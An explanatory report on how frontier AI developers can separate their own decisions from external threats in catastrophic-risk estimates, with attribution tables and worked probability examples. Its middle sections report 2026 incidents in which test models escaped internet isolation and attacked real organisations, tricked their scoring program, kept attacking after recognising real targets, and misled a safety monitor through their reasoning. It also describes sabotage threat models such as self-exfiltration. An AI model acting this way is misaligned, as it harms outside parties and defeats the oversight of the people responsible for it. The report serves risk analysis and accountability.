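# Separating a frontier AI developer's own choices from external threats in catastrophic-risk estimates

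## What a catastrophic-risk estimate covers and who contributes to it

A catastrophic-risk estimate is a developer's published judgement of how likely its AI systems are to play a part in a disaster and how bad that disaster would be. For example, in its February 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude AI models, rated the danger that its models would help someone produce novel chemical or biological weapons as "Low risk, but with substantial uncertainty". *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) similarly defines risk as the probability and severity of harm to people, a definition it takes from an engineering standard.

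The rating is ambiguous on its own. An attack with an AI model's help requires an attacker who decides to attack and a company that decided to train the model and offer it, and the word "low" covers the two together. The reader also can't tell whether "low" assumes that the company's filters work, or whether it describes the whole danger or only what Claude adds to a world that already has rival models. News coverage from the same month shows how easily a rating can be separated from the actions it covers. Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) reported that two Claude models had given small amounts of support to chemical-weapons work in tests, and that Anthropic considered the risk low but not negligible. But that rating dealt largely with what the models might do without any malicious person behind them, so anyone who took it as a judgement on human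 misuse misread it.

### Basic terms

A frontier developer is a company that trains general-purpose AI models at or near the limit of what current systems can do. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI are examples.

"Catastrophic" has no agreed size, so two estimates can give the same probability for very different levels of harm. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's standing rules on such risks, uses the word for harms like "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". Anthropic intends the plain meaning of the term and uses separate documents to address laws that set specific thresholds, such as California's SB 53. Some official scales start much lower. *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a survey by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, cites the British national risk register, which counts an event as catastrophic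 if it causes more than 1,000 deaths or tens of billions of pounds of damage. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons covers events comparable to COVID-19 or worse. One estimate the company cites puts excess deaths from that pandemic at 7 to 13 million, which is 7,000 to 13,000 times the British figure.

A threat model describes a path from an actor and a capability to a catastrophic outcome. In one of Anthropic's, roughly, a person or small group with limited resources wants to commit mass murder, a model gives them knowledge that only experts used to have, and they obtain and release a known pathogen. An estimate covers only the paths its authors chose to examine. Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, reviewed Anthropic's August 2026 estimates in *Anthropic Risk Report* and thought it odd that the company still left cyberattacks out of its core threat models. A year earlier, the Frontier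 Model Forum had listed cyberattacks among the domains on which developers were coming to agree.

Uplift is the increase in an actor's chance of success from a model's help. Developers cannot measure it on real attacks, so they use proxy tasks. In one trial that Anthropic describes, participants had two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had the internet but not Claude, and the test group had a version of Claude without safeguards. Graders from the consultancy Deloitte gave average scores of 25% to the control group's plans, 42% to plans made with Claude Sonnet 4, and 63% to plans made with the stronger Claude Opus 4, about two and a half times the control score. Everyone in the Opus 4 trial still made critical errors.

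Anthropic acknowledges that it finds it hard to estimate how much a better plan raises the chance of a successful attack. One reason is that experts disagree about the importance of tacit knowledge, the practical skill that written instructions fail to convey. If it matters a great deal, a high score on a written test is weak evidence that a model could help someone carry out an attack. Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* that safety assessments that rely on tacit knowledge as a barrier may create a false sense of security.

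A safeguard is a measure that lowers the chance that a model causes or assists harm. Some safeguards are classifiers, separate programs that check what users type and what the model answers and block dangerous content. Others protect the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that are needed to run the model. Residual risk is the risk from a developer's models that remains after accounting for its safeguards. For models that act against their makers' intentions, Anthropic's August estimate, as thezvi describes it, defines this risk as the probability that the problem occurs, multiplied by the expected harm if it does and the fraction of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent. He agrees that this formula is correct but doubts that anyone can measure the factors.

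Absolute risk is the total probability or expected harm of a catastrophe in a stated situation. Ecosystem risk is the combined risk from all developers' AI systems. Marginal risk is the difference between the risk with a given model or decision and the risk in a stated comparison case, so its size depends on the comparison chosen.

Developers use these terms inconsistently, and "absolute" causes the most confusion. In its July 2026 policy, Anthropic uses "absolute risk" for the risk that remains after its own mitigations, which is residual risk as defined above. In the February report, Anthropic used "absolute" for the risk the whole industry would impose if every developer had models and practices like Anthropic's. This is a hypothetical ecosystem risk, and the actual one could be higher because other developers may protect their models less well. A reader who assumes "absolute" means the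 same thing in both documents will compare two different quantities.

Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model inside its own company, whether or not the model is also released publicly. Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.6 for its own research and security work before selling access to it. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes a model that Anthropic had no current plans to release. An estimate that counts only public products would miss anything such a model could do inside the company.

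### Who contributes

The developer contributes first, by deciding what to train, what to use internally, what to release and how to guard it, and every later contributor works with the results. Its lapses also contribute, even without an outside attack. Anthropic deployed its first models with classifiers against biological-weapons help in May 2025, but those classifiers did not run on its contractors' traffic until April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. An estimate of misuse by outsiders therefore covers the developer's own conduct, including conduct the developer has not yet noticed.

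Malicious users reach a model through the product the developer sells, and they differ a good deal in what they can do on their own. Anthropic's policy has one threshold for people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, and another for teams with resources such as millions of dollars and recent PhDs. In a September threat intelligence report, Anthropic (2026) described misuse it had disrupted since the previous December, from fraud and surveillance to biological misuse. Capital FM's *Anthropic blocks possible attempt to use AI to make biological weapons* lists suspected state-sponsored groups, criminals and spyware vendors among those responsible, and mentions that Google had reported someone asking its Gemini model for a guide to making biological agents. These cases are attempts the companies caught, and they don't show the rate of attempts that were not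 caught.

Someone who steals a model's weights can run the model without an account, on computers that the developer's classifiers don't reach, so a developer with excellent classifiers and poor security may still carry a large residual risk. The security a developer needs depends on who might try to steal the weights. For the most capable models, Anthropic recommends defending against the strongest plausible actors outside a credible industry-wide safety regime. Members of such a regime would no longer have to treat one another as threats to their weights, so an agreement between governments could reduce the number of actors a developer must defend against, even if its security stayed the same.

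Other developers add risk through their own models, which can also be misused, stolen or faulty. They can also draw on a rival's work without stealing its weights by using distillation, which means training a smaller model on a larger model's outputs. Anthropic has accused Chinese AI firms of trying to replicate Claude's capabilities.

Governments and defenders mostly act late in the path to harm. They investigate plots, watch for outbreaks, repair software and treat the injured, and how well they do this can greatly change how much harm an attack causes. Anthropic says it treats even a modest increase in biological and chemical attacks as a high priority, partly because robust defences against these weapons are harder to build than cyber defences. Governments also write the rules that developers work under, and some run hostile programmes, so a government can be a defender in one threat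 model and an attacker in another.

The last contributor is the model itself, when it acts against instructions. Anthropic calls the main danger sabotage, in which a model with wide access inside an organisation tampers with the organisation's systems or decisions in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely. The pathways Anthropic examines include a model inserting hidden weaknesses in code, corrupting training data for future models, and copying itself out of the company's control. The model is hard to place among the contributors because nobody ordered the harmful act, yet the developer trained the model that carried it out.

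Several of these contributors will usually play a part in a single event. Anthropic treats as a separate question how much of the damage from a biological attack one could reasonably attribute to AI. It says the answer would depend on how much the model helped and what the attacker would have done without it.

### Where developers publish estimates

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on assessing and limiting catastrophic risk. The first ones date from late 2023. According to the Frontier Model Forum, more than a dozen companies had published one by mid-2025. Frameworks consist mostly of conditional rules. If a model reaches a certain capability, the developer must add certain safeguards before training it further or releasing it. Frameworks define what would count as too dangerous, but developers usually report the current level of danger in other documents.

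A system card accompanies a new model and gives the results of tests on it. Anthropic's Risk Reports appear every three to six months and cover the company's activities as a whole, including its publicly deployed models, some models it uses only internally, and its safeguards. They also give an overall level of risk and the company's reasons for thinking that the benefits justify it. A test score in a system card describes what a model can do, often with safeguards switched off, so estimating the residual risk of harm also requires an account of the safeguards.

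Most of these estimates are given in words. Frontier Model Forum explains that nuclear engineers can start from historical failure rates of components, but frontier AI developers have almost no such history, and any numbers they give often come from consulting experts. The claims on the contents page of Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) use the terms "very unlikely", "somewhat unlikely" and "low". Such terms can reflect both the estimated risk and the uncertainty about it. According to thezvi, Anthropic's arguments about misaligned models pointed to a "very low" risk, but the company settled on "low" because it had become less certain, so the published risk level rose even though the central estimate may not have changed.

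The developer also usually assesses its own risks. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* values the new reports' openness but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting. Outside reviews do exist, and they can be critical. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, examined the February rating of "very low" for automated research and concluded in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the report did not adequately support that rating.

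The prospectus for Anthropic's sale of shares has been another source since October 2026. It warns investors of risks without rating them. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* highlights passages on people who would use AI for cyberattacks or biological weapons, and on the unintended results of autonomous systems. Associated Press' *Risks Spelled Out for Anthropic Investors Include Possible Harms From Runaway AI* (2026) highlights the possibility that models develop too fast for the company to put adequate safety measures in place. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #86* that critics published a statement about the company's own risk-taking the day before the shares went on sale, and that more than 1,000 people have since signed it. Much of the disagreement is over which contributor to the risk to examine.

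### Why the split matters for decisions

Two hypothetical cases illustrate this point. In both, the yearly chance of an AI-assisted catastrophe is 10 in 10,000, and any catastrophe would come by only one route.

| Route to catastrophe (chances in 10,000 per year) | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious users of the company's public model | 6 | 1 |
| Thieves who take the company's weights | 1 | 2 |
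| The company's model acting against instructions | 1 | 1 |
| Other developers' models, by any route | 2 | 6 |
| Total | 10 | 10 |

The ecosystem risk is the same in both cases, but the residual risk from the company's own models is 8 in 10,000 in case A and 4 in 10,000 in case B. A company could well describe either as "low".

If the company decides not to release the model to the public, it removes up to 6 of the 10 chances in case A and at most 1 in case B. It removes fewer if attackers use another developer's model instead. If the company keeps using the model internally, someone can still steal the weights and the model can still misbehave.

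A classifier that halves successful misuse of the public model removes 3 chances of catastrophe in case A but only half a chance in case B. In case B, the company would reduce risk more by spending the money on security, because halving theft would remove one chance.

In case B, more than half of the risk involves other developers' models, and filters on the company's own product cannot directly reduce it. The company can ask governments for rules that bind every developer, or for defences such as early detection of outbreaks, which help regardless of which model an attacker used. Anthropic's written policy makes a similar division. It sets out what the company plans to do regardless of what its rivals do, and a more ambitious list for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone.

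## Telling the developer's own decisions apart from external threats

To separate its own part in a risk from everyone else's, a developer has to answer two questions about each route to a catastrophe: who commits the harmful act, and whose decision could have prevented it. People often treat these as one question because the same person seems to be the answer to both. If a burglar robs an office, the burglar commits the harmful act and could have prevented it by staying home. But the office manager could also have prevented it by locking the door, whoever the burglar was.

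An external threat is one in which someone other than the developer commits the harmful act. This definition leaves open who could have prevented that act. The developer, a supplier and the police might each have been able to stop the same attack.

Each row of the table below names whoever commits the harmful act, and each column names something the developer could have done differently. "Stops" means that change would have blocked that route to harm, "reduces" means it would have made the harm less likely or smaller, and "little" means it would have made little or no difference. Internal use includes giving contractors and outside testers temporary access to the model.

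| Who takes the harmful act | Not training the model | Not using it internally | Not releasing it to customers | Stronger safeguards | Stronger security for the weights | Not publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer who misuses the company's service | Stops | Little | Stops | Reduces | Little | Little |
| Contractor or tester with special access | Stops | Stops | Little | Reduces | Little | Little |
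| Thief who copies the weights | Stops | Reduces | Little | Little | Reduces | Little |
| Stranger who alters published weights | Stops | Little | Little | Little | Little | Stops |
| Rival developer whose own model does harm | Reduces | Little | Reduces | Reduces | Reduces | Reduces |
| The model, acting against instructions | Stops | Reduces | Reduces | Reduces | Reduces | Reduces |

The entries are rough judgements about typical cases. They leave out the possibility that an attacker who can't use this model will find another, which depends on the baseline.

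The first five rows all describe external threats, and in each the developer had at least two ways to reduce the risk. The training column is the least useful for practical decisions. Not building a model prevents almost all the harm that would involve it, so a critic can always trace the harm back to the decision to build it, but this doesn't help a company that already has the model decide what to do next.

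### Four hard cases

The first hard case is a user who gets past a safeguard. In a letter to Anthropic, the House Homeland Security Committee (2025) described a campaign in which spies used Claude against about 30 targets, including technology firms, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Several of the break-ins succeeded. The spies were an external threat, but Anthropic had chosen to offer Claude to the public and had decided how much its safeguards would let through.

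A developer chooses how strict to make its safeguards, and both stricter and looser ones have drawbacks. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described one such choice in a reply to a critic that thezvi reprinted. Anthropic wants its biology classifiers to miss almost nothing dangerous, so they also block a good deal of legitimate work, and competitors advertise their own models as more permissive. A developer also chooses when to release a model. Amodei says that Anthropic had models of its Mythos class in February 2026 but held back general release until June, when it had stronger safeguards against hacking. Presumably much the same hackers were active in both months, but what they could do with Anthropic's models depended on when Anthropic released them.

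The threat of weight theft depends partly on the developer's own choices, even though the developer is also a victim, because the developer decides what there is to steal and how well to guard it. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company concluded by early April that Mythos was capable enough to be a target for well-resourced attackers. It moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and cut the number of accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights. Anthropic's training had therefore raised the threat of theft, and its security measures then presumably lowered it, without any change in the attackers.

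If a developer publishes a model's weights and a stranger alters them, the developer can truthfully say that the harmful model is not the one it tested. An Anthropic experiment gives one example of how far further training can change a model. It compared Claude Opus 4.8 with a variant trained to be more willing to cheat for a high score. In a simplified simulation of an attack on an outside company, the variant attacked in 38% of runs and the ordinary model in none. Anthropic used its own data and computers, so a stranger might get weaker or stronger results. But anyone who holds the weights can try, and the developer cannot recall them. Publishing may still be the right decision, because researchers and defenders also get the weights, but it is a single decision that covers every later user.

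The hardest case for the table is a release that speeds up rivals. A rival may train on the released model's outputs or rush out its own product, and the harm may come years later from a model the first developer never worked on. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks*, criticised Anthropic's 2023 policy for counting only devastation "directly caused by an AI model" and so overlooking indirect causes, such as an international arms race set off by the deployment of advanced models. Amodei argues that a frontier company can also influence rivals for the better, because showing how to build the technology responsibly raises the standard for the whole industry. In both cases, other developers still make their own decisions, so the table can record the first developer's influence on them but not how large it was.

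In all four cases, someone other than the developer commits the harmful act, but an earlier decision by the developer changed how likely or how harmful the act was. A threat is called "external" because of who carries it out, even if the developer had some control over it.

### The 2026 test incidents

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their models had broken into outside organisations during tests of hacking ability. Neither case involved an outside attacker, so the possible causes were the developers, their partners and suppliers, and the models.

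OpenAI's models got around controls meant to keep them off the internet, then broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. OpenAI first stressed that the models had acted without malice. In July, Fortune (2026) quoted it as saying they had acted "in pursuit of solving the evaluation problem". A month later, the company said in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that models running with reduced safeguards had taken actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* has one chapter of lessons for security and another for alignment, so the company accepted that both security and alignment failures were causes.

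Outside investigators supported the part about the models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) drew on six days of work at OpenAI's premises. It found that about 1,200 agents, each supposedly confined to its own test environment, had used an unauthorised message board. Greenblatt (2026) summarises the agents' multi-day effort to trick the program that scored them. Redwood Research, where Greenblatt works, called this score-seeking misalignment rather than a longer-term scheme.

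People at OpenAI had also missed chances to intervene. The company conceded that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Greg Casar, a Democratic member of Congress who questioned both companies, wrote that an internal team had seen the models' unauthorised communication in late May but nobody escalated it (Casar, 2026). In Office of Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026), he blamed security errors both by OpenAI and in the third-party software it relied on.

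After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs and found three incidents, all in tests that an outside partner, Irregular, had built. In each test, Claude was instructed to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information, and was told that it had no internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, Claude did have access, and it broke into real organisations. Anthropic had deliberately left off the classifiers and monitoring that its released models carry because it wanted to measure what the models could do.

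Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) calls the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". (A harness is the software that surrounds a model and lets it act.) It notes that OpenAI's models had exploited an unknown flaw to reach the internet, whereas Claude had used an open path. The contrast is fair, but it is mostly about how the models reached the internet, not what they did there. One of them, Claude Opus 4.7, recognised that its target was real and carried on.

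The judgement also depended on what Claude believed, and the evidence for that was mostly Claude's written reasoning. Rep. Greg Casar and 21 colleagues wrote a letter citing Anthropic's own research finding that such reasoning often omits what drives a model's behaviour, and asked whether the company had tested the stated belief in any other way (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026).

According to Nathan Calvin, the critic to whom Amodei was replying, Anthropic nevertheless told Congress in a letter that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals", but later walked the letter back. Amodei agreed that Anthropic could have handled it better, according to thezvi.

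Two later Anthropic publications divide the causes differently. On August 31, Anthropic attributed the incidents to an operational security failure and two alignment issues: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. In September, it called the configuration error the proximate cause and the models' misaligned behaviour a second failure. It also said that in July it should not have relied on Claude's statements to make such strong claims about Claude's beliefs.

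Anthropic changed its mind mostly because of experiments in which it restarted the models partway through the recorded runs and edited the evidence they saw. Claude Mythos 5, which had uploaded a malicious software package that 15 real systems then ran, mostly kept going when the researchers made it clearer that the setting was real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often once it saw signs that nobody had authorised the attack. The third model, an internal research model, had stopped on its own in the original run, which Anthropic had called a hopeful sign in July, but it continued in most of the reruns.

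The letter's wording is consistent with these findings, but only narrowly. Anthropic still says it found no sign of a model pursuing goals beyond its assigned task, so "misaligned goals" may be the wrong description. But a model that explains away evidence and attacks a real company is behaving in a misaligned way, and a reader of the letter would not have learned of this behaviour.

For comparison, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported in August that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. The institute had given the model internet access on purpose, so an accidentally open connection can't explain that case. But it was a different test, and the safeguards were again off.

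There is probably no good way to say what percentage of the cause was misconfiguration and what percentage was the model. Anthropic believes that the incidents would not have happened if the tests had been cut off from the internet as intended. It also found that the classifiers on its released models would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. A model that stopped at the first sign of a real target would also have prevented much of the harm. If any one of several measures would have been enough, the harm required all of them to be missing, and percentages that add up to 100 would be arbitrary.

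A cause listed under "the model" or "the partner" can still result from the developer's decisions. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with some early exercises meant to teach it to accept failure and respect boundaries, and one without them. It chose the version without them because employees found it much more usable and it did only slightly worse on alignment tests, within the normal variation between runs. Anthropic now thinks that removing the exercises was "a mistake stemming from imperfect information" and probably contributed to the misbehaviour.

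Anthropic has since asked Irregular and every other organisation that tests unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to new practices, including verifying the isolation before each test, stating which targets are in scope, and monitoring runs as they happen. Anthropic could have asked for these earlier, although that is easier to see in hindsight. A fourth incident, from January 2026, involved another of Irregular's tests. SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models' 'biased reasoning'* describes how an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 made its own task impossible by mistake and tried eight times to quit. The test had no way to quit, and the model went on to attack a real machine.

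All of Anthropic's conclusions so far are about its own conduct. METR has an agreement to investigate independently, with access to transcripts and staff. According to The Decoder, METR thinks such an inquiry should establish, among other things, which safeguards were active, whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour, and whether the planned fixes would address the cause.

### The classifier gap

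The test incidents involved a harmful act whose causes are disputed, whereas nobody has found a harmful act in the classifier gap. For eleven months, Anthropic's biological-weapons classifiers did not run on traffic from contractors who rated and conversed with its models. About 50,000 contractors had around 133 million exchanges in that time, according to The Next Web. Outside vendors had vetted them, but Anthropic admits that many of the vendors could not have screened out even the less skilled of the two kinds of attacker in its policy, and that an attacker could probably have got a job at one of these vendors before April 2026.

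The cause was a software setting meant only for internal use. It turned off both blocking and logging, so no reviewer received a warning. When Anthropic found the gap, it had Claude Sonnet 5 search everything the contractors had typed. The search flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and all but 62 of the rest were deliberate tests of the models' defences. Staff read those 62, along with 30 of the test conversations, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

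This is fairly good evidence that no disaster was under way, though it relies on one Claude model to recognise dangerous requests to other models. It is weaker evidence about the risk at the time, which depended on the chance that a capable attacker would take one of these jobs during the eleven months. A good outcome doesn't show that this chance was zero.

In the table, this case belongs in the row for contractors with special access. The imagined attacker is external, and the safeguard that failed was Anthropic's. "Decision" is a slightly misleading word here, because as far as is known nobody at Anthropic chose to leave contractors unfiltered. The columns have to cover lapses as well as choices. Otherwise, the less attention a developer paid to a risk, the less control it would appear to have over it.

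Anthropic's February report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface", and the company has since revised its February rating for these weapons upward. The attackers had not changed, but the misuse estimate had been wrong about the chance that a safeguard would stop a request from people using those platforms. Anthropic now thinks it more likely that there are similar faults it doesn't know about, and an estimate of external threats should allow for them.

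### Is "misuse or misalignment" enough?

Many people in the field use a simpler division between misuse, where a person wants the harm and the model helps, and misalignment, where the model does harm that neither its developer nor its user intended. Kasirzadeh notes that Anthropic's 2023 policy already made roughly this division, with misuse and "autonomy" as its two main sources of catastrophic risk.

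There is a good case for keeping misuse and sabotage by a model separate, because they call for different evidence. For misuse, a developer can run uplift trials and track real offenders, and Anthropic has internal names for the groups it observes abusing AI. For sabotage by a model, there is no offender to track, and Anthropic relied in its February report on evidence such as training incentives and alignment tests. The remedies often differ too. Better customer screening doesn't stop a model from misbehaving for honest customers, and teaching a model to respect boundaries gives little protection against a thief who can retrain it.

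The test incidents give this some support. One of Anthropic's monitors for dangerous behaviour by its own models, when run on the record of the Mythos 5 incident, flagged only about 1% of the actions, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the setting as simulated. It flagged about half when that reasoning was removed. A developer who thought only about malicious users would have had little reason to look for this weakness. But the incidents would have been blocked by classifiers that Anthropic had built to guard against malicious users, so the remedies overlap more than the division suggests.

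The division works less well for classifying causes. In the test incidents, the models were told to attack something and attacked the wrong targets. OECD's *AI Models Cause Security Breaches, Prompting Congressional Scrutiny* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident monitor, attributes the harm to "malfunction or misuse" without specifying which. No one has found any misuse in the classifier gap, and it did not involve a misaligned model. A release that pushes a rival to rush and take less care also fits neither category.

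A more basic problem is that "misuse" and "misalignment" both place the fault with a bad user or a bad model rather than the developer. They are useful labels for the table's rows, but they leave out the columns. Someone who hears that the contractor gap was a misuse risk and that the Mythos 5 incident was misalignment still doesn't know that Anthropic could have prevented the gap by checking a setting, or that it had chosen between two versions of the model in the Mythos 5 case.

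## Breaking a misuse estimate into conditional steps

An analyst can divide a misuse estimate into three probabilities: that attackers try, that those who try get the model's help despite the safeguards, and that those who get help succeed. These estimates are conditional because each assumes that the earlier steps have happened. Estimating them separately before multiplying them lets a reader see where the developer's decisions affect the result.

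### From attempts to harm

The analyst starts by fixing a threat model, a period and a release decision. The analyst needs different numbers at every later step for a team of trained biologists than for a lone amateur, even if both want to start a pandemic. The period matters because a small chance per year can add up to a large one over the years a model is in use, and that use has no clear end if the developer publishes the model's weights. "The risk from the model" is too vague to estimate, so the analyst estimates the effect of a specific decision, such as releasing the model to the public with its classifiers on, compared with not releasing it.

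The analyst next estimates the number of attempts in the period. Police and security firms have some data on common crimes, but attempts at mass killing are rare and secret, so for these they mostly have to extrapolate from a few past cases.

The analyst then estimates the chance that an attacker gets the model's help despite the safeguards. The developer has more control over this number than over any other in the calculation. The estimate has to cover everything an attacker might do in the period, so a test of single requests can mislead. If 5% of dangerous requests get past a classifier and an attacker makes ten, the chance of at least one getting through is about 40%, assuming the outcomes are independent.

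Analysts need to estimate the chance of success twice, once without the model's help and once with it. The difference is the uplift. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) argue in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* that tests establish only a lower bound on what a model can do, because testers often can't tell whether they have drawn out its full abilities. An analyst who takes the second estimate directly from test results may therefore set it too low.

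Most attacks have several stages, so an analyst can estimate the chance of success by multiplying the chances of completing each stage. Suppose 10% of groups obtain a pathogen, 5% of those grow enough of it, and 20% of those release it effectively. The overall chance of success is 0.1%. If a model's help raised the first figure to 20% and the second to 12.5%, the overall chance would be 0.5%, even with no help at the last stage. Each percentage has to describe only the groups that completed the earlier stages. Groups that have obtained a pathogen are probably more skilled than average, so using the average group's chance of growing it would make the estimate too low.

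The number of catastrophes to expect in a year is then:

attempts × [(1 − access) × success without help + access × success with help]

"Access" here means the share of attackers who get the model's help. To turn catastrophes into expected harm, the analyst multiplies by severity, such as the average number of deaths per catastrophe. If the model also makes successful attacks deadlier, each half of the formula needs its own severity.

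### A worked example

Suppose ten capable groups try to cause a catastrophe each year. Each has a 0.1% chance of success without the model and a 0.5% chance with it, and 5% of the groups get the model's help despite its safeguards. These figures are invented.

| Situation | Chance of success per group | Expected catastrophes a year |
|---|---|---|
| No model | 0.10% | 0.010 |
| Model released with safeguards | 0.12% | 0.012 |
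| Every group gets the model's help | 0.50% | 0.050 |

The 0.12% in the middle row is the average across all groups, 95% of which have the lower chance and 5% the higher one. The three rows correspond to a catastrophe about every 100, 83 and 20 years, respectively.

Releasing the guarded model adds 0.002 catastrophes a year compared with not releasing it. The safeguards prevent 0.038 a year compared with releasing the model without them. Both statements are correct, so a developer that wanted to look good could quote only the second. The model plays a part in 0.0025 catastrophes a year, because 5% of ten groups get its help and 0.5% of those succeed. This is more than the 0.002 that release adds because the groups that got help had some chance of succeeding without it, so 0.0005 would have happened anyway.

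Severity can change the estimate a good deal. If attacks that succeed with the model's help are twice as deadly as other attacks, the guarded release raises the expected number of catastrophes by 20% but expected deaths by 45%. An analyst who used one average severity for all attacks would miss most of the increase in expected deaths.

The number of groups cancels out of the ratio between the first two rows, so the guarded release raises the risk by a fifth whether ten groups try or a hundred. The difference between the rows does depend on the number of groups, and would be 0.002 with ten and 0.020 with a hundred. A developer could therefore be fairly confident about the proportional effect of a release and still have little idea of how many extra catastrophes to expect.

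### Carrying the uncertainty through

In practice, nobody would know these inputs as exactly as the example assumes. Suppose the analyst is 90% sure that the probability of access is between 1% and 20%, and 90% sure that the model's help raises the chance of success by 0.1 to 0.9 percentage points. With ten groups, release adds 0.0001 catastrophes a year if both inputs are at their low ends and 0.018 if both are at their high ends, a 180-fold difference.

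That range is too wide if the two inputs are independent, because they are unlikely to both be at their extremes together. The usual remedy is a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws a random value for each input, with likelier values coming up more often, calculates the result, and repeats this thousands of times. If the inputs are independent and each follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, 90% of the results fall between about 0.0002 and 0.009.

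Half the results are below 0.0013, but the average is nearly twice that, about 0.0025, because a few very high results pull it up. An analyst could honestly report either figure as the central estimate. The average is usually the right one for decisions about expected harm, but it depends heavily on the worst cases, which are the hardest to estimate.

The simulation assumes that the two inputs are independent. But an analyst who generally underestimates attackers will probably set both too low, so the true range is wider than the simulated one.

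### When attempts rise as well

Now suppose the developer releases the guarded model in the same year that the number of groups doubles for unrelated reasons. The expected number of catastrophes rises from 0.010 to 0.024.

| | No model | Guarded model | Added by the release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten groups | 0.010 | 0.012 | 0.002 |
| Twenty groups | 0.020 | 0.024 | 0.004 |
| Added by the extra groups | 0.010 | 0.012 | |

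The analyst can divide the rise of 0.014 between the release and the extra groups in two equally good ways. If the analyst counts the release first, it adds 0.002 and the extra groups add 0.012. If the analyst counts the extra groups first, they add 0.010 and the release adds 0.004. The release therefore accounts for 14% of the rise in the first case and 29% in the second.

The disagreement comes from the interaction term, the part of a combined change that appears only when both changes happen. Here the release alone would add 0.002 and the extra groups alone would add 0.010, for a total of 0.012. The remaining 0.002 of the combined increase is the interaction term. It equals the ten extra groups multiplied by the 0.02 percentage points that the release adds to each group's chance of success, and it exists because the new groups can use the model too.

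More data wouldn't settle who should get this 0.002, since the analyst in the example already knows every number exactly. Rules such as Shapley shares, which average over the possible orders, can divide it, but they are conventions about fairness.

The developer's decision about whether to release the model is easier. If twenty groups are already active, withholding the model would prevent 0.004 catastrophes a year, and that is the relevant figure for the decision. The ambiguity affects only the question of how much of the rise each party caused.

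Safeguards also affect the size of the interaction term, and so how much of the risk is open to dispute. If every group could get the model's help, releasing the model and doubling the number of groups would together raise the total from 0.010 to 0.100. Of that rise, 0.040 would come from the release alone, 0.010 from the extra groups alone, and 0.040 from the interaction term. With weak safeguards, a developer's effect on risk is large and depends on the number of attackers, which the developer can't control or easily predict.

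### Attackers who react

The ten extra groups in this example appeared for reasons unrelated to the release. Suppose instead that they tried only because they had heard about it. Without the release there would be ten groups and 0.010 expected catastrophes, and with it there would be twenty groups and 0.024. The release now adds the whole 0.014. There is no interaction term to divide, because the extra attempts are an effect of the release. The totals are the same as before, so telling the two cases apart requires knowing why the groups decided to try.

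The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox made a more general criticism of this kind of multiplication in *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"* (2008). The paper examined methods that set priorities for protecting American infrastructure against terrorists, including one that the Department of Homeland Security used. In these methods, threat is the chance of an attack, vulnerability is the chance that it succeeds, and consequence is the harm it does. The ten-group calculation has the same structure, with the safeguards and the uplift included in the vulnerability term.

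One of his objections is that multiplying averages ignores possible correlation between the terms. With the ten groups, this could make the estimate wrong by a factor of three even if every average were exact. Suppose two of the groups are skilled, with a 0.3% chance of success alone and 1.5% with help, and the other eight have chances of 0.05% and 0.25%. The averages are still 0.1% and 0.5%. If only the skilled groups know how to get past the safeguards, and each has a 25% chance of doing so, average access is still 5%, but the release now adds 0.006 catastrophes a year, three times the earlier figure. If instead the skilled groups avoid commercial models for fear of exposure, and only the others use them, the same averages give 0.001.

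Cox's other objection is that attackers look at the defences before choosing what to do, so a probability of attack fixed in advance may stop being accurate as soon as the defender acts on it. He favoured two-level models, which SecurityInfoWatch's *Study findings provide new insights into terrorism* quotes him describing. In these, the "defender predicts attacker's best response to defender's own actions" and then chooses the defence that does best against that response.

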